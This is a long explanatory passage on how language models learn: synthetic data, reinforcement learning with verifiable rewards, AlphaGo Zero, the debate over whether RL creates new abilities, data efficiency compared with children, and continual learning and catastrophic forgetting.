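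Rephrasing may help because it repeats a page's content in different words, so memorising the wording no longer helps. It also lets the developer choose the form of the text, so a model that will later answer questions can practise on questions. But a faithful paraphrase adds no facts to the original. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports experiments in which paraphrases, like repetitions, became less useful as their number grew.

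Sirovatka and colleagues cite Trinity Large's good test results as evidence for its training data as a whole. They do not compare the model with a version trained without synthetic text, so it remains unclear how much that text adds.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and trains models on synthetic text alone. Producing the final corpus took about 6,100 chip-hours, or roughly 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. This figure excludes the compute used to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and to run it to produce examples for training the models that wrote the text. The small models could learn with so little compute in part because a large one had already learned from text that people wrote.

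Some synthetic data depends much less on human text. A program can generate unlimited arithmetic problems or logical derivations with answers that are guaranteed to be right. These exercises can teach a model a method, as the derivations in the experiment on training order seem to have done, but they cannot teach it facts such as the French word for "dog".

### Why the average is easier to predict than any one ability

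Suppose that a model could learn 10,000 skills, each of which would lower the loss by the same amount, and that each has an even chance of appearing in the next stretch of training, independently of the others. About half will appear, give or take one percentage point, so a developer who repeats the run will see the loss fall by almost the same amount each time, but can't predict whether a particular skill will appear.

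Many of the tests that interest developers also require several skills at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren that require arithmetic, planning and an understanding of the language. If a model's score stalls, developers cannot tell from the score alone which skill is missing, and the loss may keep falling because the model is improving at something else.

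Measuring the loss on a narrower kind of text helps a little. Reflection tracked code and web pages separately, which shows whether a change in the recipe benefits programming. The team adopted a change only if it lowered the loss without hurting the model's scores on tests of particular abilities.

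## What does learning by trial and error add?

During pretraining, a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts at a task and learns from the results, so it could in principle find solutions that nobody has written down.

Suppose a language model attempts a math problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A widely used algorithm called GRPO starts by subtracting this average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. It then changes the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The model tries more problems with its new weights, and the cycle repeats.

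The reward covers the whole attempt, so the algorithm cannot identify the useful steps from one attempt. If a successful attempt contains a harmless mistake, the mistake becomes more probable too. Identifying the useful steps takes many attempts.

### Learning Go without human examples

Early versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself.

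The program's network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and the program favours the moves the search explored most. The rules determine the winner at the end of the game. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its forecasts closer to the actual results.

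Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. The network learns from those choices, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

| Training time | Level of play |
|---|---|
| Start | Random moves |
| 3 hours | Grabs stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Shows the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive |
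| 36 hours | Stronger than AlphaGo Lee |
| 72 hours | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |

Silver and colleagues report that the program improved smoothly throughout. It played 4.9 million games in the three days. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, one game would last about 80 seconds, so roughly 1,500 games must have been running at any time. The 700,000 updates to the weights, however, had to happen one after another.

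The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred variations that had been unknown. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things people learn about the game.

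A second run trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program reached a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Without the search, the network's rating was 3,055. Much of the program's strength therefore came from the search, a procedure that people had written.

People had also supplied the rules, which in effect gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect simulator of the game. In its search, it could try any sequence of moves and compute the exact position that would result. Few tasks outside games come with a simulator that is this accurate and takes so little computation to run. The network's layout also matched the grid of the board, and the training made use of the fact that rotating or reflecting a position gives an equivalent one.

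### Problems with checkable answers

Developers of language models start trial-and-error training with a pretrained model, and often use tasks that a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs tests on the model's code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the basic version, the model gets no reward for a good idea that ends in a wrong answer.

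A pass or fail can convey at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. It conveys less when the result is predictable. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a success conveys log₂(1/*p*) bits and a failure log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits, so the average is:

information per attempt = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a success conveys almost 10 bits but is so rare that it adds only 0.010 bits to the average per attempt. The failures add 0.001, for a total of about 0.011 bits.

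The last column of the table shows how often a group of 16 attempts at one problem contains both successes and failures.

| Success rate | Information per attempt | Groups of 16 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits | 0.16% |

That column matters because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt at a problem fails, the average reward and every adjusted reward are zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model must therefore already succeed sometimes for this kind of training to improve it. AlphaGo Zero could start with no skill because its opponent was always as weak as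 it was, so every game had a winner to learn from. The search also gave it a target for every move.

Pretraining provides far more information per token than trial and error. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper limit for pretraining at about 16 bits per token. The actual amount falls as the model learns, and Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, most of which are unpredictable noise. But in learning by trial and error, an attempt at a hard problem may run to 10,000 tokens and yield at most one bit.

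Yet reinforcement learning works quickly in practice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, notes that it can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is practically impossible in pretraining. The essay suggests that the few bits of information reinforcement learning provides all concern success at the task, while most of what pretraining conveys concerns other things, such as the exact wording of a sentence. A few relevant bits can redirect a model that already knows a great deal, but they could not teach it a language from scratch.

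One way to get a model to its first successes is to add a stage of training on material that resembles the target tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found in a controlled comparison with equal computation that this stage followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

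Developers can also reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced a desired output about 0.5 per cent of the time. Training it with pass/fail rewards didn't work, but more detailed rewards raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent. However, someone has to know what counts as progress, which is harder for a mathematical proof than for a task with fixed steps.

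### New abilities or latent ones?

If reinforcement learning requires a model to succeed sometimes already, it may only bring out what the model could do before. To test this, researchers use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model's success rate on a problem is *p*, its chance of solving that problem at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@*k* at small *k* and lower it at large *k*.

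| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 1 attempt | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| After training, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Before training, 256 attempts | almost 100% | 99% | almost 100% |
| After training, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems involving images, using models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

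With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the base models' correct answers to 25 of the school mathematics problems they solved least often. For 24 of these problems, at least one solution was sound. The researchers concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already find sometimes, but had also left them unable to find some others.

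Later experiments have repeated parts of this result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but cut the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after a short period of training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Longer training, however, modestly improved reasoning.

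In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods small models knew and gave them clock arithmetic problems disguised with arbitrary symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards, and others asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. On longer problems, models that had seen only one method levelled off at about 50 to 60 per cent, while those that had seen both learned when to use each and exceeded 95 per cent, though no new method appeared in any run.

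But a 2025 paper, ProRL, reported that prolonged training let models solve problems that their base models could not solve even with many attempts. Its training run lasted about 2,100 steps, judging by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who say in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that their own 7,400-step run was 3.5 times as long. Many of the experiments that found no new abilities were much shorter than ProRL's.

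Other replies concern whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented functions that transform strings of letters. For instance, if *f* doubled every letter and *g* reversed the string, applying *f* and then *g* to "ab" would give "bbaa". After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model could handle new pairs and chains of three or more. Training on the same data by next-token prediction did not have this effect.

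For a model to learn to combine skills, its training tasks had to require combining them. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained on single functions became good at those but failed to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much the same for mathematical skills. It also reports accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. By contrast, *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent after training on the separate problems.

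The clearest evidence that training can build something new comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers pretrained a transformer on an artificial language of rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. The steps for the harder strings didn't fit within that limit, so the model could solve them only by combining steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

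With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. During this training, the model first got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds, and by about round 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. The model also reused these shortcuts on new problems.

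Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, because it copied any invalid steps in those attempts. Reinforcement learning also used the failed attempts, and made steps that were common in them less probable.

The token limit may exaggerate the difference, since the pretrained model might have solved some hard problems one step at a time with more tokens. The model also needed easier problems to start from, and 60 per cent of its training problems fitted within the limit. Still, the shortcuts were not in its pretraining data. The researchers found a similar result with an existing language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits.

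Yue and colleagues had suggested that models might need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new abilities. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. Across several training algorithms and models, trained agents kept their lead over base models as the number of attempts grew. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, though the base model might have caught up with more attempts.

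Even a lead at 1,024 attempts does not prove that an ability is new. Suppose a base model uses the right strategy once in 100,000 attempts, and training raises that to once in 100. The chance of success within 1,024 attempts rises from 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent, although the base model already had the strategy. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that changes in how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

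After training on mathematics, Qwen3-14B usually solved fewer mathematical problems within 1,024 attempts than before. On BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved, its score rose from 34 to 51 per cent. The trained model used an average of 2.7 distinct strategies per question, compared with 3.2 for the base model. About 13 per cent of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 attempts by the base model, but might have appeared in a larger sample.

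The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. When a model trains briefly on problems it can already solve occasionally, it mostly becomes more reliable, though its answers sometimes become less varied. With longer training on problems of varying difficulty, it can learn to combine known steps into procedures that the base model would almost never produce. Whether such a procedure counts as new is partly a matter of definition, since a model that chose tokens at random would also produce it eventually. Most of these experiments used small models, so they don't show how far the much longer training of leading models can go.

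### What more computation buys

In early 2025, reinforcement learning was still a small part of some developers' training. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 100,000 chip-hours, equal to 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3.

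Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying what such increases achieve. They fitted this formula to the share of attempts, *R*, that succeed on problems held back from training:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *C* the computation spent, and *A* the ceiling that the model approaches. *M* is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 20 per cent for *R*₀, 60 per cent for *A*, 10,000 chip-hours for *M* and 1 for *B*, the results are:

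| Chip-hours | Success rate | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | |
| 10,000 | 40% | 16 points |
| 100,000 | 56% | 16 points |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 3 points |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long training run for a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours.

The ceiling depends on the training method. Calculating the last layer with more precise numbers raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, because small rounding differences between the chips that generate attempts and those that update the weights had disrupted learning. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who relies on short runs could pick the wrong method.

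A better starting model also helps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that in Khatri and colleagues' study, a larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation to overtake the model with 8 billion weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that the pretraining loss of very small models predicted their performance ceilings.

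A ceiling is hard to locate in advance. In the table, the first two tenfold increases in computation bring equal gains, so a developer who stopped at 100,000 chip-hours might expect another 16 points from the next one. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-shaped formula and a version with no ceiling to 200 steps of training, and often could hardly tell the two fits apart. When they continued training to 350 steps, a model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the formula with no ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off.

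*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning outside language models, ratings like those used for Go rise by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in computation. Forecasts based on this trend were reliable for up to a hundred times as much computation.

### How far the gains carry over

A model that improves at the problems it practises does not necessarily improve at others. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task.

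Their explanation is that training makes the strategies that solve the practice problems more common, including on other problems the model treats as similar. The model also improves on those problems if they need the same strategies, but if they need different ones, it may stop using methods that had worked.

Skills carry over more easily when the model already has the parts they require. Yuan and colleagues found that a model that had learned to combine string functions could also combine operations in a different task, without practising combinations there, if it already knew the individual operations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a number game in which a model must reach a target by combining given numbers. Training carried over to larger sets of numbers and to solutions with unfamiliar structures. The model mastered solutions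 that split the work into balanced parts before it mastered solutions that required one long chain of dependent steps, and some long chains remained difficult.

Reinforcement learning also seems to disturb a model's other abilities less than training it to imitate worked solutions does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that imitation lowered scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found the same tendency, with exceptions. For example, on a test of graduate-level science questions, the version of Qwen trained to imitate worked mathematical solutions beat both versions trained by reinforcement learning.

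## Why do models need so much more experience than people?

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that a child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. That comes to between 16 and 156 million words by age thirteen, and a keen reader adds about 10 million a year from books. A hundred million words by adolescence is a reasonable figure for a child in a talkative home, but too high for many others.

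Microsoft (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens. The hundred million English words the child heard make roughly 130 million tokens, so the model was trained on more than 200,000 times as many. The child would need about three million years to hear that much language at the same pace. Yet Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

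A word count leaves out most of a child's experience. Children see and touch things and find out what happens when they drop them. Adults often speak to children in short sentences about whatever is in front of them, and the children can answer. Most of a model's training text comes from strangers writing about things the model has never encountered.

The senses can help a machine too. According to Scientific American, researchers trained a model on 61 hours of footage, about five waking days, from a camera on one child's head, and it learned to connect words with what the child saw. But sight cannot be essential, because children born blind also learn to speak. The Max Planck Institute's *Brains over Bots* describes researchers who argue that children learn language faster because of how they learn from their input, not how much input they get.

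### A head start from evolution

Many animals have almost no time to learn. The neuroscientist Zador notes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice dig the kind of burrow their own species digs, even when foster mothers of another species raise them. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that this wiring also lets animals learn quickly.

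The genome is too small to contain the whole wiring diagram. It has about 3 billion letters, and since there are four possible letters, each carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, called synapses. To specify where one synapse leads, the genome would have to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes about 37 bits:

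10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes

Listing every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even without the strengths of the connections. A person therefore can't inherit every connection, as a roundworm with 302 neurons can.

Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has to contain rules for wiring a brain, and a short rule can specify many connections. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, is enough to lay out a grid of any size. Experience then fills in the details. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces the first time they see any, but still have to learn to tell individuals apart.

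On this view, training has to provide a model with what people get from both evolution and childhood. Evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, so comparing a model's training with one child's experience leaves out most of what prepared the child to learn. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, takes a similar position in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, saying that "humans are intelligent from the start."

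The bottleneck also limits how much this explanation can account for. At two bytes per weight, Beam's 501 billion weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the genome. So people can't inherit anything like the contents of a pretrained model. They could inherit wiring rules, some drives and a way of learning.

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) tested whether wiring alone can give a network an ability by searching for networks that worked without trained weights. They started with very simple networks and gave every connection in a network the same weight. They tested each network with six different values of that weight, kept the best designs, altered them slightly and repeated the test. One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it.

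| Weights | Score with the wiring they found | Score with conventional wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random weight for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random weight shared by all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best shared weight | 723 | 8 |
| Every weight trained | 932 | 918 |

When all the connections shared one weight, the wiring they found could do most of the task without training, while the conventional network was useless. The same method produced a network that recognised about 92 per cent of handwritten digits. But the first row shows that the wiring doesn't work with just any weights.

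In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave large image networks random weights and never changed them. They gave each connection a score, kept only the highest-scoring ones, and used gradient descent to adjust the scores. The connections kept from one network classified photographs as accurately as a somewhat larger network with trained weights.

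Both experiments still relied on learning to produce an ability. Gaier and Ha found their wiring by trial and error over many generations, and Ramanujan and colleagues used training images to decide which connections to keep. The experiments do show that a network's structure can store what has been learned, and that a later network could inherit it.

Such a structure would also have to fit through the bottleneck for evolution to pass it on. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using a small network as the genome of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network had a label of ten binary digits. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the weight of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small network to the resulting weights, used it to generate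 new starting weights for the large network, and repeated this 500 times.

A genome of 1,973 numbers could generate a network of 636,010 weights that recognised 94 per cent of handwritten digits with no further training. A fully trained ordinary network recognised about 98 per cent.

This gave the network a head start but mostly did not make it learn faster. On a set of colour photographs, a generated network began at 76 per cent instead of 10, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network trained to 76 per cent. A genome evolved on digits slightly slowed learning when the task changed to recognising clothes. There were some gains elsewhere. When gravity was increased by half in a simulation of a running animal, a network that had passed through the bottleneck adapted faster than one that had inherited all its weights directly.

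So the experiments support Zador's claim that a small genome can encode specific abilities. They give much weaker support to the idea that it can encode an ability to learn unfamiliar things, which we would need to explain how people learn algebra.

### A better learning algorithm

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, discussed this question in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He accepts that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, since our ancestors needed good eyesight for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although small children spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

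Our ancestors did not need mathematics or programming. Sutskever argues that if people learn quickly and reliably even in fields that barely existed until recently, inherited knowledge of those fields can't be the reason. He suggests that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

People may need less experience partly because they have something like a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. In basic reinforcement learning, a model gets no reward until the end of an attempt, but a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Learner drivers can tell that they are driving badly without anybody scoring them, and Sutskever says they are ready after about ten hours.

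He doesn't think value functions are the whole answer, because he believes a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. He has ideas about a more fundamental principle but declined to describe them, so other researchers can't test them.

I find two gaps in the argument hard to close.

Mathematics is recent, but it may draw on much older abilities, such as language, planning and a sense of space. Pupils also follow a course that teachers have refined over generations, while a model in pretraining gets its text in no particular order.

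The argument also overlaps with Zador's, because any learning algorithm in the brain is a product of evolution. Sutskever describes a patient who lost all emotion through brain damage and then took hours to choose a pair of socks, which suggests to him that evolution hard-wired part of the human value function. The core code for training a language model takes only several hundred lines, so a general way of learning would fit easily into the genome's 750 megabytes, making it a more plausible inheritance than detailed knowledge.

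### More subjects than any person

Models may also need more text because they learn about far more subjects than any person does. No person has studied law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages and can also discuss them all in French. If 30 trillion tokens were divided equally among 100,000 subjects, each subject would get 300 million, only a little over twice what a child hears in thirteen years. Sutskever says that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply".

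A fairer comparison is how much language a model and a child each need to learn the same thing. The Pythia models' grasp of English word forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, about 8 to 80 times the child's 130 million. This gap is still large, but it is thousands of times smaller than the gap in total reading. The models' developers also weren't trying to limit how much data they used.

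Narrower text helps small models. Frank cites TinyStories, a collection of simple stories with a restricted vocabulary. Small models trained on it became surprisingly competent. But a larger language model wrote the stories, so the small models benefited indirectly from its much longer training.

The breadth of what models learn can't fully explain the difference, because people also need less text to learn a single subject. A student who reads a dozen chemistry textbooks of 150,000 words each has read 1.8 million words and may be fairly good at chemistry. The student starts with other knowledge gained since childhood, but a pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge when it learns something new.

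### Training on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on a limited amount of text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, limited to 10 million and 100 million words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares these amounts to what a child hears up to the age of thirteen.

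Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and comprehension of short texts, so the result does not extend to writing software or proving theorems. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text by difficulty, mostly without success.

Other researchers fix the amount of text and let computation grow. This matters to developers in practice because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

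The obvious way to use extra computation is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text. After many more, the model gets worse at predicting new text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a standard model performed best around the sixteenth pass.

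Kim and colleagues looked for ways to get past this point, using 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard method, too many passes or too many weights raised the loss on new text. They then increased weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this change, larger models kept doing better, and the trend suggested a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

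Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, worked better still. Three models with 300 million weights each were enough to beat 3.43. One likely reason is that a single network tends to settle on one useful feature and neglect others, as in the experiment with digits and photographs. Networks with different starting weights may settle on different features.

Kim and colleagues estimate that a developer who combined all these changes could match the standard method with 5.17 times less text. This figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size, but some of the gain is available at a practical size. When they trained one model with 300 million weights to imitate an ensemble of eight, the single model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage. In a separate test, they continued training existing models on mathematical text. An ensemble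 that used 4 billion tokens beat the usual method with 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens, slightly less than the child's share. During each run, they repeatedly lowered the learning rate to let the model settle into a solution, saved a copy, and raised the rate to push the model towards a different one. After a while, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. Finally, they combined the copies' predictions, giving more influence to the copies that helped most on text held back from training.

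With 960 passes in total, the combined models reached a loss that a standard reference method would need about 12.9 times as much text to match. On three tests of science and common sense, the average saving in text was about 16-fold. Most of the saving came from known techniques, since an ordinary ensemble had already achieved about a 10-fold saving on the loss.

The models were still far from a thirteen-year-old's abilities. They answered 49 per cent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren on which guessing gives about 25 per cent. If a 12.9-fold saving carried over to a run of 30 trillion tokens, the model would still need about 18,000 times as much text as a child. Nobody has tested whether it would carry over.

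Researchers keep raising the number of times a model can repeat its training data before repetition stops helping. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that better training choices, including smaller batches, raised it from 112 to 240 passes through the data for a model with 153 million weights. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that a fixed amount of text limits both the useful size of a model and the useful number of passes, but that the limit depends on the training method.

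### Does any known limit stand in the way?

No known theorem prevents a machine from learning as efficiently as a person. The no-free-lunch theorem does not, because it applies to people as much as to machines. Zador makes the narrower point that no known principle rules out a vision algorithm that learns as efficiently from unlabelled images as present methods do from labelled ones.

Sutskever calls the human example "a proof that it can be done". It proves that a physical system can learn from as little experience as people do, but not that today's chips could do so at a reasonable cost. He acknowledges that neurons may perform more computation than researchers think, which would make the task harder.

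Even a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would have to study medicine before treating patients, because a hundred million words of family conversation contain very little medical information.

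## Can a trained model go on learning, and can its abilities be copied?

A language model normally stops learning before its release, at least in the sense that its developer fixes its weights and nothing users type changes them. Liu, Cao and Li point out in *RAG or Learning?* that this ties the model to a snapshot of the world at the time of its training.

Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. One set can serve all users at once, and the developer can test it before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* adds that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi also warns in the article that earlier safety tests may not hold for a model that keeps changing.

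### Learning from text and notes

A model with fixed weights can still learn from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. If a user pastes in three invoices labeled with a company's codes, the model may be able to choose the right code for a fourth. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some models now have windows of a million tokens or more.

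When the conversation ends, the model loses all of this. The same essay compares the model to patients with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones, and so rely on diaries. Developers have similarly let models write notes to a file, and software puts the relevant ones into later conversations.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models gain from their own earlier work. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. A model that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, some tables get new names, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

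They ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions and calculated how much of the possible improvement the memory produced. For example, if a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 per cent. These are some of the averages over six kinds of task:

| Model | What it keeps | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
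| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Short memories, retrieved when relevant (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | A playbook, revised after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems built to manage memory. The table mostly supports this, although Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error reach nine points. Models often kept early mistaken conclusions even when feedback contradicted them. Stronger models have appeared since. The test also favours the full history, because each series had only tens of problems. A year of work would not fit in a context window, so a model would have to work without some of it.

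### Why new training damages old abilities

The obvious alternative is to train the model further on what it has missed, but training on new material alone can destroy old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it still affects large language models.

The earlier model with two inputs, each with its own weight, shows how this happens. Training on its one example, in which inputs of 1 and 1 should give 2, left both weights at 1. Suppose the developer now trains it only on a new example, in which inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is 0, the second weight doesn't affect the answer and stays at 1, while the first weight rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but it answers 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

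The model could have fit both examples with weights of 3 and −1. It forgot the earlier one because gradient descent follows only the slopes for the current data, and the slopes for the new example did not lower the second weight. In a large network, most weights contribute to many abilities, so training on one subject can shift weights that other abilities depend on, with nothing to preserve those abilities.

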